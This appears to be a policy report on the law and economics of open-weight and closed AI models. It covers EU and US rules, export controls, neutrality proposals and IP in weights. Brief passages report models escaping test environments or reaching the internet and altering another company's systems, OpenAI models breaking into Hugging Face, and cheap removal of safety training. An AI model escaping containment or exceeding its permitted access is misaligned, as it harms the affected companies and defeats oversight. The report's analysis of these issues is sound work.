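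Open developers may also depend on closed models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than collecting new data. Companies routinely distill their own models, as Google did to make Gemma from Gemini. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, but whether it infringes copyright is unclear.

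American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling closed models on a large scale. RedMonk calls these accusations unsubstantiated, and nobody has publicly shown how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored several leading closed models on one index, so distillation alone is unlikely to explain all of its ability. But a high score does not rule out substantial distillation, because a developer could combine answers from several closed models with its own training methods.

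If open developers rely heavily on distilling closed models, they will find it hard to build better ones, and closed developers could widen the gap by limiting access. RedMonk thinks fear of distillation already makes some American developers more reluctant to publish weights. Competitors also cannot distil a model that its developer uses only internally, so the strongest unreleased models would be the hardest for open developers to match.

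## What does current law require of open releases?

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans publishing model weights. The EU exempts some open models from part of its AI Act, and several American states regulate the largest developers whether or not they publish weights. The US government has mostly encouraged American open models while looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones.

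### What the EU waives and what it keeps

Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. A developer that uploads weights to a public hub for download in the EU counts as a provider, wherever it is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which duties do not apply to developers of free and open-source models. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

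| Duty | Free and open-source model | Same model, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
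| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | Yes |

The exemption exists because publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use is already fairly transparent. But these reveal little about the training data, so the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data. The policy must explain how the developer respects copyright owners who have opted out of text and data mining. The summary is much less than the full dataset that some critics of the OSI want, but many open-weight developers would not publish even a summary voluntarily.

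To qualify, the developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may sell optional support, but it cannot charge for commercial use or for use above a certain scale. A licence also does not qualify if it requires companies with many users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do.

The EU's test is looser than the OSI's in one respect. The European Commission's guidelines accept licence terms that forbid dangerous uses, provided the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular users. BLOOM's licence might therefore pass the EU's test, although it would fail the OSI's. But another passage in the guidelines allows no restrictions on use beyond crediting the developer and sharing on similar terms, and the two passages are hard to reconcile.

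A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, the finished products that contain models. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) argues that the exemption is very limited in practice and that the Act doesn't define such systems precisely, which encourages companies to build "openish" ones. Kazeeva concludes that the Act discourages people from contributing to European open-source projects. The guidelines address the lack of precision for models, where the conditions are now fairly specific.

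### Kimi K3 under the EU test

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as Willison recorded, but larger businesses need Moonshot's agreement to resell the model. The Commission says a model loses the exemption if its developer requires a separate commercial licence or payment for large-scale use. Moonshot therefore appears to have all the ordinary duties, including providing technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU.

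Whether K3 also poses systemic risk depends partly on how much computation its training used. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. If K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, like its successor K3.1 Pro, it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens.

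Moonshot trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably over the compute threshold. The official count also includes fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate private training data. If K3 is over the threshold, Moonshot would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties in the last row of the table. It could argue that K3 poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission would decide.

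The fully open OLMo 3.1 32B, by contrast, has a qualifying licence, Apache 2.0, and a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, far more than its developer used. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, and that licence also qualifies. But GLM-5.2 would still lose the exemption if its training took it over the threshold. GLM-5.3 is a harder case because its licence requires a security review from very large companies that want to host it. Z.ai could call this a safety measure, but a rule that depends on a company's revenue looks more like a commercial restriction.

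### Modified models and enforcement

Someone who modifies an open model can also become a provider, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If nobody outside the developer can estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations, which is far more than almost all fine-tuning uses.

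This limit spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it can miss people who remove safeguards. The tampering experiments showed that an attacker needs very little compute to undo a model's safety training, so they could greatly increase the risk while staying far below the limit. The Commission could still treat the attacker as a provider, because the compute figure is only indicative, but it would first have to find them.

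The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall might stop hubs and cloud companies in Europe from offering an open-weight model, but it would not delete copies people already have.

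The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplified the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Developers had hoped it would bring relief, but while it postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, it did not change the model rules or their enforcement date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but the threshold appears to be unchanged. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

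Enforcement may be slow. The Next Web reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 employees when the enforcement powers took effect, and had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Access is not a problem with open-weight models, because the unit can download them.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a developer cannot avoid the law by publishing the weights.

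New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

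A developer that publishes weights can meet many of these duties as easily as one that doesn't. It can write a framework, test the model before release, protect whistleblowers and let auditors examine its records. California's requirement that developers describe how they secure their weights applies only to unreleased weights, so it doesn't conflict with publication.

Incident reporting is harder, because the developer usually learns of misuse only from outsiders. A short reporting deadline achieves little if the developer never hears of the incident. A promise in the developer's safety framework to suspend a dangerous model also does little unless it applies before publication.

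These laws may also miss some of the most capable open models. By the same estimate as before, K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU threshold. Moonshot probably used fewer tokens than that. A smaller developer could also cross the compute threshold but escape the heaviest duties because its revenue is too low, even though people can misuse its weights just as easily as a rich company's.

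### The federal testing exemption

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them. The plan was a policy statement and gave developers no legal right to release anything.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models, but did not plan to make it public. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, reports that the framework excludes American open-weight models. The framework asks developers to submit closed American models voluntarily if benchmarks show "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities. Open-weight models might face testing later if their capabilities advance sharply.

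Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association were prominent among the supporters of open models who had campaigned against restrictions. The arguments for the exemption are partly about competition and partly about geopolitics. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, published an essay warning that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models. That risk is a good reason not to ban American open models, but a short test before release would be a much smaller burden than a ban.

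A more technical argument is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy (2026) replies in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people can also fine-tune or distill closed models to get around their safeguards. That comparison is rather weak, since the provider of a closed model can restrict fine-tuning and block suspicious customers. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards first, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did before their open releases.

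MacCarthy also points out that open and closed models can fail in similar ways. The open model Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's site. An outside contractor's error let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during testing, and the model then altered another company's systems. Meta was already planning to release the weights of a later version, and the exemption would have spared that version from government testing.

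If the government tested open models, it would have to decide what to do with one that failed. MacCarthy wants a ban on dangerous models, enforced through hubs such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Opponents say people abroad would download the weights elsewhere. A ban would keep most American businesses from using the model, but it would not stop a determined attacker who had a copy and enough hardware. MacCarthy therefore also wants cooperation with China and would make access to the American market depend on passing safety checks.

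A mandatory system would probably also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections in case they are.

Congress has not settled these questions. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in late August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to consider the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

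Another proposal, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. A developer can do that only for copies running on its own servers. Unless Congress limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, the bill could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of these models.

### Why export rules reached a closed model

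Export rules limit who may receive sensitive goods, software and technical information. In the United States, the Commerce Department's rules generally exclude software and technology that the owner has published, partly to protect the free exchange of information. Model weights that anyone can download fit this exclusion fairly well.

The Biden administration followed the same logic in January 2025, when it announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some AI models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the requirement covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

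On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a new kind of control, telling Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards (Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

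The legal basis was doubtful. The department relied partly on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a hosted model involves any release, since the customer sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and concluded in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

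The department could reply that customers can extract some of a model's abilities by distilling it through ordinary access. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program. The deemed-export rule still doesn't cover finished programs. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, arguing among other things that the model's outputs are information the government isn't allowed to restrict.

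Export controls might have a firmer basis in a model's individual answers than in access to the whole model. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably produce technical information that export rules already cover, whatever the government does about weights. But this theory also fits hosted models better than open ones, because when someone abroad runs an open model on their own computer, no American provider sends them the answer.

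Export law currently gives developers an odd incentive to publish everything. Doing so largely puts them beyond the reach of government orders, which can still restrict companies that keep their weights private and monitor their customers. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, the day after the order to Anthropic, so some of the customers who lost access could switch to it.

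### Where controls could still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, the stages where a few companies handle something that many others need.

The government's power to control model weights is clearest before publication, when only the developer and its partners hold them. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone direct access to private weights probably counts as releasing technology. The government could therefore control private transfers to foreigners more easily than it could control chatbot access. Stopping a developer from publishing weights would be a much larger step and would directly raise Vagle's free-speech problem.

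Hardware is another chokepoint because the largest open models need many specialised chips. Controls on chips or rented computing could limit who runs these models at scale, but would do less about smaller models or large ones compressed to fit ordinary machines. Cloud companies and model hubs are a third possibility, as MacCarthy suggests, but American law reaches only some of them.

### Chinese models and Chinese rules

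American officials have talked about restricting Chinese open models more than they have acted. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. By November the administration was considering a milder measure, to require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report.

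Disclosure would cost little and would help customers who care where a model comes from. It might also lead them to confuse the risk to their data with the risk of hidden faults or biases in the model's weights. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service, told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. That arrangement protects customers' data, but it cannot rule out problems in the weights. Representative John Moolenaar, who is investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, made a similar point in supporting disclosure.

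Limits on government purchases are patchy. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, but no ban on Chinese models seems to cover the whole federal government. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Sanctions would be more disruptive, and would probably first affect large cloud companies that resell Kimi K3, because they need a contract with Moonshot. Interconnected warns that these contracts, a new source of revenue for Moonshot, also create a new risk as American policy tightens. Sanctions could stop such deals even if the weights remained easy to download.

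China does not appear to have a rule specifically about publishing weights. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in China, but not research and development that stays private. A developer can therefore face strict content rules for its chatbot in China while publishing the underlying model for the rest of the world. As far as is publicly known, Z.ai chose on its own to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

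That freedom may not last. A July 2026 Lawfare column predicts that the Chinese government will soon become uncomfortable with companies publishing powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. This is a guess about Beijing's intentions, but China has as much reason as the United States to fear cyberattacks that use freely available models. If China restricted releases, American businesses would lose the source of most of the open models they now pay to use, regardless of US policy.

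## Can AI companies be obliged to serve everyone on equal terms?

Businesses that cannot count on a steady supply of good open models will keep buying access to closed ones, whose owners can refuse them. One remedy leaves the models in private hands but gives their owners public duties. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, traces the idea to the fourteenth century, when English courts already applied such a duty to inns. American lawmakers later placed similar duties on railways, telephone companies and banks.

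### Four tools from utility law

Lawyers call these rules the law of networks, platforms and utilities. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman adapt four of its tools to AI, alongside public options, which are government-backed services that compete with private ones.

Structural separation, or keeping two layers under different owners, is an old remedy. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so they had no reason to favour some shippers over others. Narechania and Sitaraman think the clearest use for it is in cloud computing, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to stop selling their own AI models. A regulator can easily check compliance, because it only has to establish whether a company owns a forbidden business. But separation also removes any real benefit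 of running two layers together. Narechania and Sitaraman are unsure how large that benefit is between chips and cloud computing, and suggest that regulators could hold off on separating those two.

Interoperability rules make competing services work together. American telephone companies had to connect calls to one another's networks and let departing customers keep their numbers. Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* describes an earlier example, which began with the Bell System, then the operator of most of the country's telephones, forbidding customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines. Regulators began to undo this ban with the Carterfone decision of 1968. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the change led to the answering machine, the fax machine and the computer modem.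 The equivalent for AI might be a common API that let developers move an application from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting it. They would still have to test it again, since two models rarely answer in the same way.

Non-discrimination rules let a company own businesses at both layers but oblige it to treat outside customers no worse than its own products. Regulators traditionally made companies publish their prices and charge everyone the same. These rules are useful even after a separation, because a company with no applications of its own can still favour some customers over others. But they are harder to enforce than a separation, because the regulator has to watch how the company behaves or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to anger their supplier.

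Under rate and service regulation, a public body sets the price, usually high enough to cover costs and a reasonable profit, and may also set standards of service. Equal treatment can require price regulation because a model developer could otherwise charge every application, including its own, the same ruinous price. Its own applications would be unharmed, since their payments would stay within the company. But setting rates for AI would be difficult because the price of a given level of ability falls so quickly that an approved price would soon be out of date.

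### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Rate regulation makes most sense for a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more. Natural monopolies arise when fixed costs are high and each extra sale costs little. If a company spends *F* on developing a model and *c* on each unit it sells, its average cost for *q* units is *F*/*q* + *c*, which falls as sales grow. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run. A company that sells a billion units of a million tokens each has an average cost of $2 per unit. If two companies each develop such a model and split those sales, their average cost is $3.

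Narechania argues that machine learning has these characteristics, and that user data strengthens the leader further. But running a model is expensive, as OpenAI's heavy spending on inference shows, and the larger *c* is, the less a company gains from size. High fixed costs also don't always leave only one company in the market. Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, points out that three large mobile networks compete across the United States, although each had to spend billions of dollars on its own equipment.

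Sales figures suggest that the market has a few strong rivals rather than one dominant company. Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), a study of business spending on AI, estimates the following shares of spending on language models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

The leader changed within two years, which is unusual for a utility. Yet the three companies' combined share rose, so it did not become easier for a fourth to join them. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper sceptical of early regulation, argues that a single winner is unlikely partly because chatbot users gain little directly from one another, whereas a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one.

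Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader exploits its customers for a few months before losing its place. This seems a little too pessimistic about prices, because the leading models have often been close in ability. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) observes that a coding company cut off by Anthropic in early 2026 could have turned to equally capable models from OpenAI or Google. But all three sell their own coding tools, so each might have a reason to refuse to serve a competitor.

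The case for setting model prices as if AI were a natural monopoly is therefore currently weak. The case for a non-discrimination rule assumes only that many businesses depend on suppliers that also compete with them, which is already true in coding. According to Brookings, Anthropic's Claude Code, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cursor have roughly equal shares of the market for coding tools, and Cursor built much of its product on Anthropic's models.

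### The AI Neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to impose such a rule on foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Citing Menlo Ventures, they say the market for access to these models was worth $37 billion in 2025, but that figure covers all business spending on generative AI, including $19 billion on applications. Businesses spent $12.5 billion on model APIs, about a third of the total. The $12.5 billion may be somewhat low, because Menlo Ventures (2025) left out the revenue of cloud companies that serve models. Brookings repeated the larger figure, as did Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. The error does not affect the companies' shares of the market.

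The report's appendix contains a model statute, with a central rule adapted from the Communications Act of 1934. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or the versions of a model they can use. A provider could still sell faster service at a higher price if the offer was open to all similar customers. The statute would also forbid a provider to:

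- sell access to a model only in a bundle with an unrelated product
- favour its own businesses, partners or investments when computing power is short
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with it

Providers would have to publish their prices, their reasons for denying service and their rules on who gets priority.

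The statute has no size threshold and covers anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, or who owns or controls such a provider. It also defines "foundation model" much more broadly than usual, to include almost any software component that uses statistical methods to turn inputs into outputs. A two-person start-up selling access to a translation model would have the same duties as OpenAI. The rule might even apply to Moonshot's separate licence deals with companies that host Kimi K3, since Ramzanali and Rajan think open-weight developers can discriminate through licences too.

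Providers would not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or companies on official lists of sanctioned or dangerous entities. They also would not have to obstruct compliance with the law or with court orders. The last exception, on crime and security, is badly drafted. Under its wording, the law would not require providers to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses providers from guarding against crime, but Ramzanali and Rajan evidently meant to allow them to guard against it. Congress would have to correct this and choose an enforcer, which the draft leaves open.

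### What the rule would have meant for Windsurf

The proposal's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025 it had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two companies had agreed on a deal. Less than a month later, before either company had announced it, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users left for competing tools.

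Anthropic gave two explanations. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for lasting partnerships, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered Claude again, so the harm was temporary, though a company with less money might not have survived it.

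Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cut-off, and they are probably right about the period before any takeover. Anthropic still supplied other coding companies, such as Cursor, and none of the exceptions covers a customer that might soon have a new owner. A shortage of capacity would have been a poor defence if Claude Code had kept its own supply.

The answer would have been less clear if OpenAI had completed the purchase. The statute doesn't define "similarly situated", so Anthropic could have argued that a subsidiary of its main rival was a different kind of customer because it might help OpenAI copy Claude through distillation. The statute also compares customers with one another, so a court would have to decide whether a product like Claude Code, which Anthropic runs itself, counts as a customer.

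In a similar case in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, after SpaceX bought the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). SpaceX also develops the Grok models. OpenAI said that, based on past experience, it had no confidence that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor*). A neutrality rule would presumably require OpenAI to show that this fear was reasonable.

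A provider's terms of service can defeat a neutrality rule. Brookings reports that Anthropic forbids customers to build any "competing product or service" with its models, while Google and OpenAI forbid them to develop competing models. A workable law could let providers ban distillation if the ban applied to everyone, but it would have to override terms that also block competing applications.

### Why American antitrust law would probably not help

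Antitrust law already restricts monopolies, and one theory within it looks promising for a company like Windsurf. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a company must give competitors reasonable access to something they cannot do without. The competitor has to prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. Competitors cannot feasibly build their own.
3. The monopolist has denied them access.
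4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Windsurf could have proved the last two fairly easily, since Anthropic had been supplying it until then. It would have struggled with the others, because Anthropic had well under half of the market for model access, and OpenAI and Google had built their own models.

The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to endorse the essential-facilities doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon had given the rival poor access to its network. The Court rejected the antitrust claim and warned that forcing companies to share the source of their advantage could discourage both them and their rivals from investing. It neither adopted the doctrine nor ruled it out. In a later case, the Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell broadband lines to rival internet providers, and therefore no duty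 to offer them a price at which they could compete.

Two features of *Trinko* might still help an AI company that loses its supply. The Court distinguished an earlier case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company had ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf looks more like *Aspen Skiing*. The Court also gave weight to the fact that regulators were already policing access to Verizon's network. Abrams (2025), in *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI Memory Duty to Deal*, notes that no regulator polices access for AI, which strengthens the argument for letting antitrust courts intervene. The company would still have to prove monopoly power.

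Even a successful lawsuit could take years and would bind only one company. The Federal Trade Commission could try to write a general rule under its existing powers, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect companies would challenge it in court. They therefore prefer a new law, though in March 2026 Brookings thought Congress was unlikely to pass one.

### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) comes closer to a neutrality duty. It places obligations in advance on "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The European Commission does not have to prove that a gatekeeper dominates a market or that its conduct has harmed competition. Among other things, the Act limits how far gatekeepers can favour their own products.

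But the Act applies only to services that the Commission has designated. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 services, such as Google Search, Apple's App Store and WhatsApp. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the gatekeepers, and none of the services is a model API or a cloud service. The review concluded that the Act did not need revision, and the Commission chose not to add generative AI as a new category, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*.

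The DMA can still affect AI indirectly. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the Commission will apply it to AI features inside designated services, and that some AI products might count as virtual assistants, a category already in the Act. The Commission is also making Google open Android functions to competing AI services. In 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Designation could eventually help model developers that rent computers from those companies, but not an application maker that has lost access to Claude.

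On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data. The designation does not require OpenAI to supply anyone's application. A European company in Windsurf's position would therefore have had to rely on ordinary competition law and prove that Anthropic was dominant.

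### Investment, scarce chips and dangerous users

The Supreme Court's worry about investment applies to AI too. A neutrality rule would not cap prices or make a developer hand over its weights, so a company could still profit from building a better model, but it could not use that model to shut competitors out of the market for applications. This loss could be significant, because some analysts quoted by Brookings expect models to become cheap commodities and think profits from applications will have to pay for the data centres.

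The history of the Bell System offers mild reassurance that regulation need not harm research. Lawrence cites research that found more patents, and more varied ones, across the telecommunications industry after the government broke up the company in the 1980s. Many people had feared for Bell Laboratories, its celebrated research arm, but the number of high-quality patents it produced did not fall. However, Bell was an old monopoly with slow-changing technology, while AI developers replace their models within months. ICLE warns that rules written too early could freeze a market that is still developing. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that regulators who wait may find the companies too powerful to regulate. A size threshold, which the Vanderbilt draft lacks, would at least exempt new developers from the rules while they try to catch up.

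Chip scarcity is a weaker objection, because a provider that cannot serve everyone can still ration fairly, for example by cutting all similar customers' limits by the same proportion. The draft's ban on favouring affiliates during a shortage would require something like this. But the ban appears to cover only the computing power a provider uses to offer its models, so the provider could still move chips from customers to training. Regulators probably should not prevent that, because they would then be deciding how much research a company may do.

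A provider must also be able to refuse dangerous users, including people who are not on any government list. Telephone companies are only a partial guide. They serve nearly everyone and answer thousands of police requests a day, but they only carry calls, whereas a model might itself write the instructions for an attack. A corrected security exception would let providers block suspicious customers and reserve some models for vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. To stop companies from using safety as a pretext, the law could make them publish their criteria, apply them to their own partners, and give rejected customers reasons and a quick appeal.

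### Discrimination that customers cannot see

A provider that is forbidden to refuse a competitor can still serve it badly. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect most discrimination to take this form. The provider could put a competitor's requests further back in the queue, return more errors, limit how much text the model can take in, or hold back new features. A model that chooses among tools and services to complete a task could also steer work to the provider's own. A customer who notices slow answers cannot tell whether the provider is favouring somebody else or is just busy.

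Besanson and Celani propose that an auditor repeatedly measure how fast and reliably a provider serves its own products and outside customers, comparing similar requests from the same region, at the same level of demand and the same tier of service. A gap of more than about 15 percent that lasted seven days would call for an explanation. One measure is the time within which the provider completes 95 percent of requests. If that was 4 seconds for the provider's own coding tool and 4.8 seconds for a competitor's, the competitor's service would be 20 percent slower, and the provider would have to justify the difference if it lasted seven days. It might have a good reason, such as running the tool and the model in the same building.

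The auditor would need the provider's internal records, because outsiders can time only their own requests. Besanson and Celani would therefore impose these duties only on companies that customers cannot easily leave, that keep a lasting lead over close substitutes, and that sell competing applications. This scope is much narrower than the Vanderbilt draft's and would spare small developers. But proving a lasting lead could take longer than a start-up can survive without access, so a ban on sudden cut-offs might have to apply to more companies than the audits do.

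Audits of speed and errors would also miss some advantages a developer can give its own products. It can train a model to work especially well with its own coding tool, and its engineers can start adapting that tool months before customers see the new model. Regulators could require equal access to new versions from the day of release, but they could hardly make a company design its models with competitors' products in mind. Structural separation would remove the incentive to favour its own tool, but it would also keep model developers out of coding, where Brookings thinks their skills benefit customers.

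## Can law make AI models common property?

A neutrality duty would give outsiders fair access to a closed model but leave the weights with its developer. If the model were common property, anyone could copy, run and alter it, and no owner could withdraw that permission. No country appears to have a law that makes privately developed models common property. Researchers and lawyers have proposed several ways to do this, and whether these proposals are likely to succeed depends on what protects a model today.

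### What protects a model now

Closed developers rely mainly on secrecy. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, so a developer can sue an employee who leaks the weights or a competitor who steals them. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, suggests that this protection could be particularly effective when only a model's outputs leave the organisation. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because their other legal protection is limited. Closed developers also rely on contracts, since customers have to accept their terms of service.

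Patents are less useful. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* explains that, in the EU, weights are not patentable as abstract mathematics alone, but they may form part of a patentable solution to a technical problem.

It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that it probably doesn't in the United States. Copyright there requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

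Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code is a translation of something programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also doubt that developers could claim the weights as a database of their training material, because developers rarely own that material and collecting everything on the web takes little creativity. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but other programmers can write a substitute.

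European law has a similar problem with copyright, but the EU also has a special database right, which rewards substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* suggests that this right might cover model weights. The French law firm Dreyfus, in *how to protect an ai trained model* (2026), denies that a trained model is a database in this sense. The right is in any case available only to people and companies based in the EU, so it would not help the American and Chinese developers of the leading models.

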